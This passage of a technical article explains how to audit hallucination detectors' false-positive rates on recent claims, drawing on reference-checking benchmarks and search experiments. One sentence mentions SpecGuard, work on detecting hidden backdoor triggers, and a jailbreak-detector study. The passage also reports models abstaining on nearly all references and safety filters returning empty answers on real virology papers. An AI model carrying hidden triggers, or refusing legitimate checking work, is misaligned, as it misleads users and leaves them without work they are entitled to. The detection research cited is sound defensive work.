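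Luna did better with OpenAI's own web search, with 11 of 443 verdicts wrong. The same calculation puts its FPR at no more than about 5%. That is a strong result for true claims about changes after the cutoff, though it excludes abstentions. Most of the facts had also been public for weeks or months, so the result doesn't show how Luna would perform on news from the same morning.

### Snippets, pages and old associations

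Walters and colleagues found that answers based on snippets alone were outdated more often than answers for which the model opened a page. Across all models and tasks, 87 of 1,366 snippet-only answers (6.4%) were outdated. The rate was 1.7% when a model opened a page without citing it, and 1.3% (8 of 632) when it cited a page it had opened.

Opening a page may not explain the whole difference, because the models that rarely opened pages may also be worse at using evidence. The topic also matters. On athletes' clubs, where old and new values were about equally common in the snippets, the open models gave outdated answers in 20.2% of cases without an opened page and 2.1% of cases with a cited page. The 2.1% figure is based on only 48 answers.

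These rates measure answers rather than flags on true claims, but a detector that relies on an outdated snippet will probably flag the new value.

The earlier test that put an athlete's Wikipedia page in the prompt also had a version in which the models had to find that page in the search list. In that version, gemma-4-31b accepted 14 of 50 outdated claims, all without opening a page, but it accepted none when the page was supplied. For qwen3-8b, supplying the page only halved the number from 16 of 49, so some errors remain even when the model doesn't have to search.

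To investigate the remaining errors, the researchers measured how strongly each layer of a model supported the old and new answers. One prompt contained the claim that the footballer Anthony Gordon played for Newcastle United, followed by a page naming Barcelona. When qwen3-8b failed on such prompts, the new club typically scored higher in some of the upper layers, but the old club overtook it near the final layer. The page had raised the new club's score without lowering the old club's enough.

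The prompt stated the old club, so the model may have been repeating the prompt rather than overriding the page from memory. When a detector checks a true but recent claim, the prompt states the new fact, so the same tendency would make a false positive less likely. The experiment therefore does more to explain why detectors accept outdated claims than why they reject true ones.

The order of a detector's steps may also matter. Yu, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that the more a model reasons before it searches, the less it uses the evidence it retrieves. In tasks where models had failed to find the one outdated line in a list of facts, Walters and colleagues repeated the question after each opened page, which corrected 41 of 157 failures (26%).

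### When a missing record counts as proof

Lookups can also make a detector worse. In HALLMARK, Kim and colleagues gave some models access to databases and let others call *bibtex-updater*, a program that compares a reference with several databases and reports whether the details match. The results below are for the older set of references, whose real papers date mostly from 2021 to 2023.

| Verifier | Detection rate | FPR |
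|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no lookups | 78.1% | 12.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with bibtex-updater | 99.0% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5.1, no lookups | 83.7% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.1 with separate databases | 96.7% | 47.8% |
| GPT-5.1 with bibtex-updater | 98.0% | 47.0% |
| bibtex-updater alone | 82.0% | 5.1% |

Sonnet caught nearly every false reference once it had the program, but its false positive rate more than tripled. Kim and colleagues attribute the increase to models flagging a reference as soon as one lookup fails to find a match.

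The 43.1% probably reflects the instructions as well as the use of tools. The prompt with lookups described a "not found" result as suggesting a hallucination and allowed only "valid" and "hallucinated" as verdicts, while the prompt without lookups also allowed "uncertain". Sonnet therefore had to guess when a lookup was inconclusive.

The same setup can work well when the databases cover the claims. On 341 references that ChatGPT had written, 172 of them real, GPT-5.1 had an FPR of 4.5% with bibtex-updater and 28.5% without it. Kim and colleagues explain that the real references were journal articles that the databases covered cleanly. The databases do not cover new papers as cleanly.

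To isolate the effect of a missing record, the researchers removed the language model. A program searched Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv for each title and applied three rules to identical results:

| Rule | Detection rate | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Flag if any database has no match | 83.5% | 72.9% |
| Flag if fewer than half have a match | 41.7% | 20.1% |
| Flag only if none has a match | 25.1% | 4.9% |

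The strictest requirement for flagging reduced the number of real references flagged from about 374 to 25. It also reduced the number of false references caught from about 506 to 152, because many of them kept a real title and changed the authors or conference. The real papers had been out for years, so gaps in coverage caused most of the false positives, and index delay would add more for newer papers.

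#### Checking first, then searching

Kim and colleagues also built a two-stage system. Bibtex-updater decided the clear cases and sent the rest to a model that could make up to five lookups. With Sonnet as that model, the system caught 99.0% of the false references and flagged 3.7% of the real ones. With GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.4, it flagged 3.9% of the real ones.

The researchers developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark, so they treat these results as an upper bound on performance. Bibtex-updater accepted 498 references, flagged 384 and forwarded 237 to the second stage. At most 21 of those 237 were real, because the system accepted 494 real references in total and Sonnet accepted only two references of any kind. The second stage's task was therefore easy, since flagging all 237 without further search would have kept the FPR at about 4%.

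A set of biomedical references was a harder test for Sonnet, as bibtex-updater reached no verdict on about 108 of the 152 real papers (71%). When Sonnet judged the undecided cases, the system's FPR rose from 11.2% to 18.9%, so Sonnet flagged about 12 of those 108. This is encouraging, but the papers dated from 2021 to 2023, so the databases had had years to add them.

The only larger test of the program on newer papers is hard to interpret. On a set of 200 real references, whose biomedical papers all dated from 2026, bibtex-updater alone had an FPR of 37.5%. Kim and colleagues blame untidy records, such as different years for online and print publication. They argue that recency can't affect a program that queries live databases, but their own account of index delay suggests it can. The rate fell to 11.2% on a cleaned set, but that set also replaced the 2026 papers with older ones, so it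 is unclear how much of the improvement came from cleaner records.

### Absence, contradiction and the cost of caution

The database experiments suggest that a detector should keep searching or abstain when one source has no record of a claim, and flag the claim when a suitably dated source contradicts it.

The date matters because an article from December 2025 that names Chriss as PayPal's chief executive doesn't contradict a claim about who holds the job in October 2026, while a reliable report from last week that names him would. The contradiction must also concern the fact itself, since a different spelling or print-edition year is weak evidence that a paper doesn't exist.

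How much a missing record means depends on how often the source lacks true claims of the same age. If false claims never have a record, then:

odds that the claim is false after finding nothing = odds before × (1 ÷ share of true claims the source lacks)

Suppose a database lacks 2% of three-year-old papers and 60% of papers from the past week (invented figures). Failing to find a paper then multiplies the odds that it is fabricated by 50 if it is supposedly three years old, but by only about 1.7 if it is supposedly from the past week. Checking three databases helps less than it seems to, because all three may not have added a new paper yet. A detector should therefore abstain when a claim is more recent than the usual delay in adding papers, even if every database lacks the paper.

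This caution means that some false references go unflagged. Bibtex-updater gave no verdict on 154 of the 1,119 references in the main test. Its published rates imply that about 105 of these were false, which is nearly all the false references it failed to catch. It still returned "not found" for 52 references, which the test counted as flags. If it had abstained on those too, its detection rate could have fallen from 82% to about 73%.

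The loss could be larger outside the benchmark. Only about one in eight of the false references in this test described a wholly invented paper, compared with 40 of the 72 real-world cases that Kim and colleagues classified. There may be no source that contradicts a wholly invented paper, and the same is true of invented news. Recent reports that Lores runs PayPal contradict the claim that David Dorman does, but probably no source mentions a secret board meeting that never happened, so under this rule the detector would abstain on the meeting instead of flagging it.

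Instructing a detector to abstain may not be enough to make it do so. *Over-Searching in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* found that search generally made models more accurate on answerable questions but worse at abstaining on unanswerable ones. An auditor should include claims for which the search returns nothing useful and check how the detector handles them.

### Auditing search and judgement separately

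An auditor can't tell from a single false positive rate whether to replace the search engine or the model. To find out, the auditor needs to save the retrieved evidence and record how the detector used it.

*Freezing* the evidence means saving the search results and the full text of every listed page, so that each detector receives the same material. Snippets alone aren't enough. In the experiment by Walters and colleagues that compared search lists with supplied pages, the saved collection held only about four of the ten listed pages per fact, so a model could fail because the page it tried to open hadn't been saved.

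The pages given to the detector should come from real searches. *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* compared real evidence for claim checking with two synthetic datasets and found that the synthetic text often lacked the complexity and variety of search results. An article written by a language model for the audit would probably be too easy for the detector to use.

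For each claim, the log should contain:

- every query, with its time and any error message
- the results in order, with their snippets and publication dates
- the pages the detector opened and the passages it received
- the verdict and the reason given

The auditor then marks whether any retrieved text supports the true claim and whether the detector opened that text. The following invented results cover 200 true recent claims.

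| Evidence for the true claim | Claims | Flagged | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None in the results | 40 | 30 | 75% |
| Only on a listed page that the detector didn't open | 60 | 12 | 20% |
| In text that the detector received | 100 | 3 | 3% |
| Total | 200 | 45 | 22.5% |

Search failed to find support for 40 claims. The detector flagged 30 of them, which produced two thirds of the false positives. A better search engine might prevent these flags, but the detector should also have abstained, so the auditor should record each one as both a retrieval failure and a judgement failure. The three flags in the third row are judgement failures only.

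The groups may differ in difficulty, so a controlled comparison is also useful. The auditor runs each claim with the original search results, then with a supporting page added to the results, and finally with that page in the prompt. If the FPR falls from 22% to 14% to 3%, better search accounts for 8 points and opening the right page for another 11. The remaining 3% are errors of judgement. The auditor should test invented recent claims the same way, using the most relevant real page instead of a supporting one.

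Repeating the searches a day, a week and a month after each event would measure the delay that Kim and colleagues describe but don't quantify. It would also give the share of true claims with no supporting result at each age, which the formula for missing records uses.

A frozen test can't replace a test of the live product. Luna opened no page in 53.6% of its searches with OpenAI's live tool, compared with 9.9% with the frozen lists. But its claim-check accuracy was higher with the live tool, at 97.5% against 89.6%. The frozen lists also removed any advantage from a well-chosen query. An auditor can use the frozen lists to compare detectors and locate their errors, but needs a dated live run to estimate the FPR that users would face.

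## Abstentions, thresholds and what to report

The easiest way to lower a false-positive rate (FPR) is to abstain. A detector that labels every claim "uncertain" never flags a true one, so its FPR is zero, but it is useless. In one published test, two well-known models came close to doing this.

### A reminder about the cutoff

Kim and colleagues, who built the HALLMARK test of reference checkers, added a short note to their prompt. In it, they reminded the model that its training data have a cutoff and told it to answer "uncertain" if the paper might be newer or if it could not confidently recall it. They tried the note on 448 references dated 2024 or later (300 real and 148 false) and on 150 older ones, half of them real.

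| Model | FPR on recent papers, no reminder | FPR on recent papers, with reminder | Abstained on recent references, with reminder | Abstained on older references, no reminder | Abstained on older references, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 75.9% | 0.0% | 94.4% | 0.0% | 52.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 80.9% | 0.0% | 99.8% | 0.2% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.5% | 47.0% | 19.2% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
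| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.6% | 9.7% | 48.9% | 3.3% | 8.7% |

GPT-5.1's 0.0% is weak evidence of a low FPR, because the model gave a verdict on only about 25 of the 448 references, and Kim and colleagues don't report how many of those were real. Even if all 25 were, no flags would be compatible with a true FPR of 11% (one-sided 95% confidence limit). Qwen3-235B's 0.0% is even weaker evidence, because the model abstained on 99.8% of the references and gave only one verdict.

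The reminder also made GPT-5.1 much worse at catching false references. It could have flagged at most 25 of the 148 (17%), whereas without the reminder it caught 95.8% of those it judged. It also abstained on more than half of the older references, even though its training data could have covered them.

Sonnet 4.6 responded much better to the reminder. It abstained on about half of the recent references but on fewer than one in ten of the older ones, and its FPR on recent papers halved. Its cutoff may be as late as August 2025, so its training data could have included many of the "recent" papers. Gemini 2.5 Flash's results changed little. The four models responded so differently that an operator would have to test the reminder on each new model.

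### Two false-positive rates and an abstention rate

Each true claim ends up flagged (F), passed (P) or abstained on (A), which gives three rates:

- FPR over all true claims = F ÷ (F + P + A)
- FPR over answered true claims = F ÷ (F + P)
- Abstention rate on true claims = A ÷ (F + P + A)

The first equals the second multiplied by the share of true claims that the detector answered.

Sonnet's 9.7% is its FPR over the true claims it answered. Its FPR over all true claims depends on how many real papers it answered, and the published totals give only a range for that number. Sonnet gave about 229 verdicts, at most 148 of them on false references, so between 81 and 229 were on real papers. At 9.7%, it flagged between 8 and 22 of the 300 real papers, which puts its FPR over all true claims between about 3% and 7%.

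An editor who wants to know how many honest authors the detector would wrongly flag needs the false-flag rate over all true claims. The rate over answered claims is more useful for judging how far to trust a verdict. For GPT-5.1 with the reminder, both rates are zero, and only the abstention rate shows the problem. An audit should therefore report all three rates, separately for new claims and controls.

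#### What happens to an abstention

The right score also depends on what the operator does with an "uncertain" verdict. Kim and colleagues scored their own program, bibtex-updater, in three ways on the older references:

| Treatment of abstentions | Detection rate | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 99.2% | 5.6% |
| Counted as passes | 82.0% | 5.1% |
| Counted as flags | 98.7% | 14.0% |

The program's output is the same in every row. If an editor treats "could not verify" as grounds for suspicion, the FPR to report is 14.0%.

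Readers should also check that a comparison uses one rule throughout. In the paper's main results, the language models' abstentions are left out, while bibtex-updater's count as passes. The program's detection rate of 82.0% therefore appears next to Sonnet's 91.6%, although under the models' rule it would be 99.2%. (Kim and colleagues state both conventions and publish the alternative scores.)

Software often wrongly records failed requests as abstentions. When DeepSeek-R1 checked a separate set of 831 references, 180 requests failed and were recorded as "uncertain". Its detection rate was 80.9% excluding those requests and 64.4% counting them as passes. On the recent references, 151 requests failed, including all 148 about false references, so a detection rate cannot be calculated. Safety filters can have a similar effect. Both Anthropic models returned empty responses for the same 5 of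 152 real biomedical papers, and all 5 were on virology or immunology.

An auditor can compare detectors that abstain at different rates by making them abstain equally often. Kim and colleagues sorted each model's verdicts on the older references by confidence and set aside the least confident tenth. Claude Opus 4.7's FPR fell from 15.4% to 9.8%, and Sonnet's from 16.1% to 11.9%. DeepSeek-V3.2's barely changed, from 70.2% to 69.9%, so its stated confidence barely helped identify its false positives. An auditor should repeat this with recent claims, because a model may be just as confident when it rejects a true claim that contradicts its old data.

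### Why a threshold set on old claims fails on new ones

Engineers commonly set a detector's threshold by scoring a few hundred true claims and picking the value that only 5% of them exceed. The false positive rate on later claims will then be about 5% if true claims keep getting similar scores.

New true claims may well score higher than old ones, for the same reasons as with closed-book detectors. In this invented example, scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and new claims, both true and false, score 2 points higher than old ones. An engineer has set the threshold at 1.64 using old claims.

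| Claims (invented numbers) | Average score, true | Average score, false | FPR | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0 | 3 | 5% | 91% | 0.98 |
| New | 2 | 5 | 64% | Almost 100% | 0.98 |

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Adding 2 points to the score of every new claim doesn't change the order among them, so their AUROC is still 0.98 even though the FPR has risen from 5% to 64%. Pooling new and old claims hardly reveals the problem, because with one new claim for every nine old ones, the overall AUROC is 0.96, which most readers would call excellent.

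Other kinds of detector can also need different thresholds for different kinds of text. *SpecGuard* (2026) detects hidden triggers that make a language model misbehave. Its AUROC was at least 0.965 on three kinds of text and 0.874 on a fourth, but the scores of harmless inputs differed so much between them that a threshold suited to one could fail on another. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that when a detector of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules) has its threshold set on curated harmless prompts, its FPR may be very different on real users' messages. Neither paper tests recent facts, so they support the mechanism but don't show how large the effect would be for such facts.

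Engineers also can't assume that a detector's score is the probability that an answer is a hallucination. A detector is *calibrated* if, for example, 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are hallucinations. In *HalluScan* (2026), a comparison of hallucination detectors, the best-calibrated method had an AUROC of 0.527, barely better than guessing. The method with the second-highest AUROC (0.638) gave most answers scores between 0.05 and 0.20, but 39% to 69% of the answers in that range were hallucinations.

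#### When an average hides the hard cases

A single AUROC can also hide a group on which the detector fails. Darshan, A and colleagues (2026), in *The Detectability Gap*, asked four models each question three times and used disagreement among the answers as the detector's score. For the model LLaDA on general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, the overall AUROC was 0.61, but it was 0.96 for errors that varied between samples and 0.51 for errors that the model mostly repeated.

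Darshan and colleagues point out that this contrast is partly circular, because agreement both defines the two groups and produces the score. When they used other measures of how much the responses varied, the gap shrank from 0.35–0.46 to 0.08–0.29 but remained in all 12 combinations of model and question set. An outdated answer that a model gives every time would belong to the harder group, so an audit should report AUROC separately for outdated and invented claims.

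#### A detection rate that rises for the wrong reason

In the invented example, the detection rate rises from 91% to almost 100% on new claims because the detector flags more true and false claims alike, even though it has become no better at telling them apart.

Several models did the same on HALLMARK's recent references. The most extreme was Qwen3-VL-235B, which caught 100.0% of the false recent references, compared with 86.0% of the older false ones, but also flagged 88.7% of the real recent ones. Reporting only recall would make this look like an improvement.

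#### Separate thresholds for old and new claims

In the invented example, raising the threshold for new claims to 3.64 restores an FPR of 5% and a detection rate of 91%. Finding that threshold requires true recent claims with reliable labels, which are the scarcest kind.

*Conformal* methods show how many true claims an auditor might need. For a target FPR of 5%, the engineer scores *n* true claims, ranks them from lowest to highest, and uses the score at position 0.95 × (*n* + 1), rounded up, as the threshold. The average FPR will then be at most 5%, if future true claims resemble those used to set the threshold. The smallest workable *n* is 19, which makes the highest score the threshold. But the 5% is an average over possible sets of claims, and with 19 claims, one set in 20 would give a threshold with a real FPR of 15% or more. With 199 claims, the real FPR would be between about 3% and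 8% nine times out of ten.

The guarantee of a conformal threshold does not extend to claims that differ in kind from those used to set it. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses such a threshold to warn of robot failures, and treats performance under changed conditions as something to measure. Performance on claims newer than those used to set the threshold must also be measured. An engineer who calibrates on claims from the first three months after the cutoff will need fresh claims a few months later.

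The operator also has to know which threshold applies to a claim, which is difficult when the claim has no date, as in "Enrique Lores is the CEO of PayPal". The probe for changed facts by Elbadry and colleagues might help to sort such claims, though nobody seems to have tried this.

Second, some detectors offer few distinct thresholds to choose from. In HALLMARK, the models stated a confidence with each verdict, but these values clustered at a few numbers. For seven of the eight models tested, moving the threshold improved F1, which combines precision and recall, by less than 0.35 points. For the eighth, Gemini 2.5 Flash, it improved F1 by 8 points but raised the FPR to as high as 34.3%.

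### What a flag is worth when false claims are rare

Someone who receives a flag wants to know how likely it is to be right. That is the detector's precision, and it depends on π, the share of checked claims that are false:

precision = (detection rate × π) ÷ (detection rate × π + FPR × (1 − π))

Kim and colleagues use 2% as a realistic value for references in conference papers. Applied to Gemini 2.5 Flash and 10,000 references, 200 of them false, the formula gives:

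| | Older papers | Recent papers |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 50.0% | 84.4% |
| FPR | 10.0% | 59.5% |
| False references flagged | 100 | 169 |
| Real references flagged | 980 | 5,831 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 9.3% | 2.8% |

The model caught 69 more false references among the recent papers, but it also wrongly flagged nearly 5,000 more real ones. The ratio of the detection rate to the FPR, which is how many times as likely the model was to flag a false reference as a real one, fell from 5.0 among older papers to 1.4 among recent ones.

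Precision is much higher on benchmarks because they contain so many false items. In HALLMARK's older set, 54% of the references are false, and Gemini's precision works out to about 86%. That figure would mislead a venue where the actual precision was 9%.

Even 2% may be too high an estimate of the share of references that are false. The company GPTZero found fabricated references in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, about 1% of *papers*, and each paper has dozens of references. If 0.5% of references are false, Gemini's precision is 2.5% on older papers and 0.7% on recent ones. An auditor who doesn't know the rate of false claims in use should give precision for several plausible values.

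A detector with low precision can still be useful. If a missed fabrication would do serious harm and checking a flag takes seconds, a team may accept 30 false alarms for each fabrication it catches. To decide this, the team needs the detector's precision on recent claims, because the figure for older claims would mislead them.

### How many claims an audit needs

For *n* independent claims and a measured FPR of *p*, the usual 95% margin of error is:

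margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

At an FPR of 12%, 300 true claims give a margin of about 4 percentage points and 30 give about 12. With 30 claims, in other words, the real rate could be close to zero or above 20%. HALLMARK's first test of recent papers had only 30 real references, and Kim and colleagues later built the set of 300 to get tighter estimates. (For small samples or rates near zero, the Wilson interval is more accurate than this formula.)

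Comparing new claims with controls takes more data than estimating either rate alone. With 300 new claims and 300 controls, both flagged at a rate of about 12%, the margin of error on the difference is about 5 points. An audit of that size could easily detect GPT-5.1's 35-point increase but would probably miss a 2-point one. Abstentions reduce the sample size. If a detector answers half of 300 true claims, the margin of error on its FPR over answered claims is also about 5 points.

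#### Several claims about one event

The formula assumes that each claim is independent evidence. PayPal's February 2026 press release could supply one claim each about Lores, David Dorman and Jamie Miller. A detector that finds the release will probably pass all three, and one that misses it may flag all three.

Suppose an audit has 300 claims from 60 events, five from each, and verdicts within an event have a correlation of 0.5. The standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3. The 300 claims give about as much information as 100 independent ones, and the margin of error at an FPR of 12% grows from about 4 points to 6.

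In practice, the auditor can avoid estimating the correlation by resampling whole events:

1. Draw 60 events at random from the 60, allowing repeats.
2. Take all the claims from each event drawn and calculate the FPR.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) recommends the same approach for robot trials, where neighbouring steps of one trial are related, and also recommends keeping each trial entirely in one part of the data. For an audit, this means claims about the same event should not appear in both the set used to choose the threshold and the set used to measure the FPR.

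### Prompts, dates and models that change

A margin of error covers only the luck of which claims entered the sample. Other choices can move the FPR much further.

Kim and colleagues gave four models the same 150 older references, 69 of them real, with four versions of the prompt. The table shows the FPR for each.

| Model | Standard prompt | Without the list of error types | Encouraging "uncertain" | Shortened |
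|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 58.0% | 42.0% | 25.0% | 21.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 89.9% | 76.8% | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.1% | 10.1% | 1.5% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.0% | 8.7% | 8.7% | 10.1% |

Changing only the prompt wording shifted the FPR by 37 points for GPT-5.1, 30 for DeepSeek-V3.2, 11 for Sonnet and 4 for Gemini. The ranking of the models barely changed, so rankings are safer than rates to carry over from one prompt to another.

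Every alternative prompt also lowered the detection rate. The version that cut Sonnet's FPR to 1.5% cut its detection rate from 90.9% to 66.7%. When a model returns verdicts instead of graded scores, the prompt in effect sets the threshold. An auditor who tries several prompts should therefore choose one using claims separate from those used to measure the final rates. Kim and colleagues did this when they used software to search for a better prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. On references the software had not used, the FPR fell from 46.8% to 22.4% and the detection rate from 87.1% to 74.6%.

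#### A prompt without a date

HALLMARK prompted models to judge whether a reference's year made sense but did not give them the current date. The eleven models tested had false positive rates between 94.8% and 100% on real biomedical papers from 2026. Opus 4.7 flagged 94.8% of these papers, but only 7.3% of the machine-learning papers from 2024 and 2025.

Opus flagged only 12.5% of biomedical papers from 2021 to 2023, so the subject did not cause the false positives on the 2026 papers. The stated reason was the future date in 89% of the false positives on the 2026 papers and 2% of those on the older biomedical papers.

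A near-total failure may thus have occurred largely because the models used the wrong current date. Stating the date in the prompt, as Walters and colleagues did, might prevent much of it, but Kim and colleagues did not test this. Until that test is done, their results for 2026 papers can't show how often these models would reject a new paper simply because it was unfamiliar.

#### The same name, a different model

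Companies can change a hosted model without changing its name. Kim and colleagues ran the older references through two Anthropic models on 5 May and again on 2 September 2026, with the same prompt and settings.

| Model | FPR, May | FPR, September | Detection rate, May | Detection rate, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.7% | 16.1% | 78.1% | 91.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.2% | 15.4% | 75.2% | 90.6% |

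Opus's FPR rose by 8 points in four months. In May, its FPRs on older and recent papers differed by 0.1 points. An auditor who compared September's result on older papers with May's result on recent ones would find that Opus did 8 points better on recent papers, but that difference would come from the change in the service. New claims and controls should therefore go through the detector in the same session, preferably in mixed order.

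Random variation between runs was much smaller. Three runs of GPT-5.1 on 150 references gave FPRs with a standard deviation of 0.9 points.

Failed lookups add to the instability of detectors that search. In one of Kim and colleagues' runs, 53.7% of the references had at least one lookup that never finished. With access keys and a slower pace of requests, this fell to 10.0%.

### A reporting checklist

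Raw counts are the most useful thing an auditor can publish, because readers can calculate every rate in this section from them. A full report would include:

- **Detector:** the exact model version, the full prompt and whether it states the date, the settings, any search tools, and the date of every run.
- **Cutoff:** the developer's stated date and the effective cutoff from a test.
- **Claims:** their sources, the number of claims and of separate events, the way the auditor made the false ones, and the as-of date of the labels, since old labels expire.
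- **Definition:** what counts as false. When Kim and colleagues counted flags on real papers with wrong details as errors, 16 of 20 detector configurations changed rank.
- **Counts:** true and false claims flagged, passed, abstained on and lost to errors, for each range of claim gaps and for the controls.
- **Rates:** both FPRs, the abstention rate and the detection rate, with 95% intervals from resampling whole events.
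- **Threshold:** its value and the age of the claims used to set it.
- **Precision:** the expected share of correct flags at one or more stated rates of false claims.
- **Search:** the share of failed lookups and the date of the evidence.

The table below gives the main results for GPT-5.4, whose cutoff is 31 August 2025. The counts, FPRs and detection rates come from Kim and colleagues. The gaps, intervals and precision are calculated from those figures, with gaps based on the publication year. A dash marks a figure they don't give for this model.

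| Papers | Claim gap, in months | Real references | Abstained | FPR (95% interval) | Detection rate | Precision if 2% are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning, 2021–2023 | −56 to −20 | 513 | 0% | 22.8% (19–27%) | 76.7% | 6.4% |
| Machine learning, 2024 | −20 to −8 | 161 | 0% | 28.0% (22–35%) | 85.3% | 5.9% |
| Machine learning, 2025 | −8 to +4 | 139 | 0% | 56.8% (49–65%) | 92.3% | 3.2% |
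| Biomedical, 2021–2023 | −56 to −20 | 152 | – | 11.2% (7–17%) | – | – |
| Biomedical, 2026 | +4 or more | – | – | 100% | – | – |

GPT-5.4 did not abstain on the machine-learning papers, so its two FPRs are the same there. The first row includes 22 preprints from February 2026. If the model flagged all of them, its FPR on the other 491 papers was about 19%. The third row mixes papers from before and after the cutoff, and an auditor with the conference dates should split it. Only the last row consists entirely of papers newer than the cutoff, but its 100% rate may be largely due to a prompt that did not state the date.
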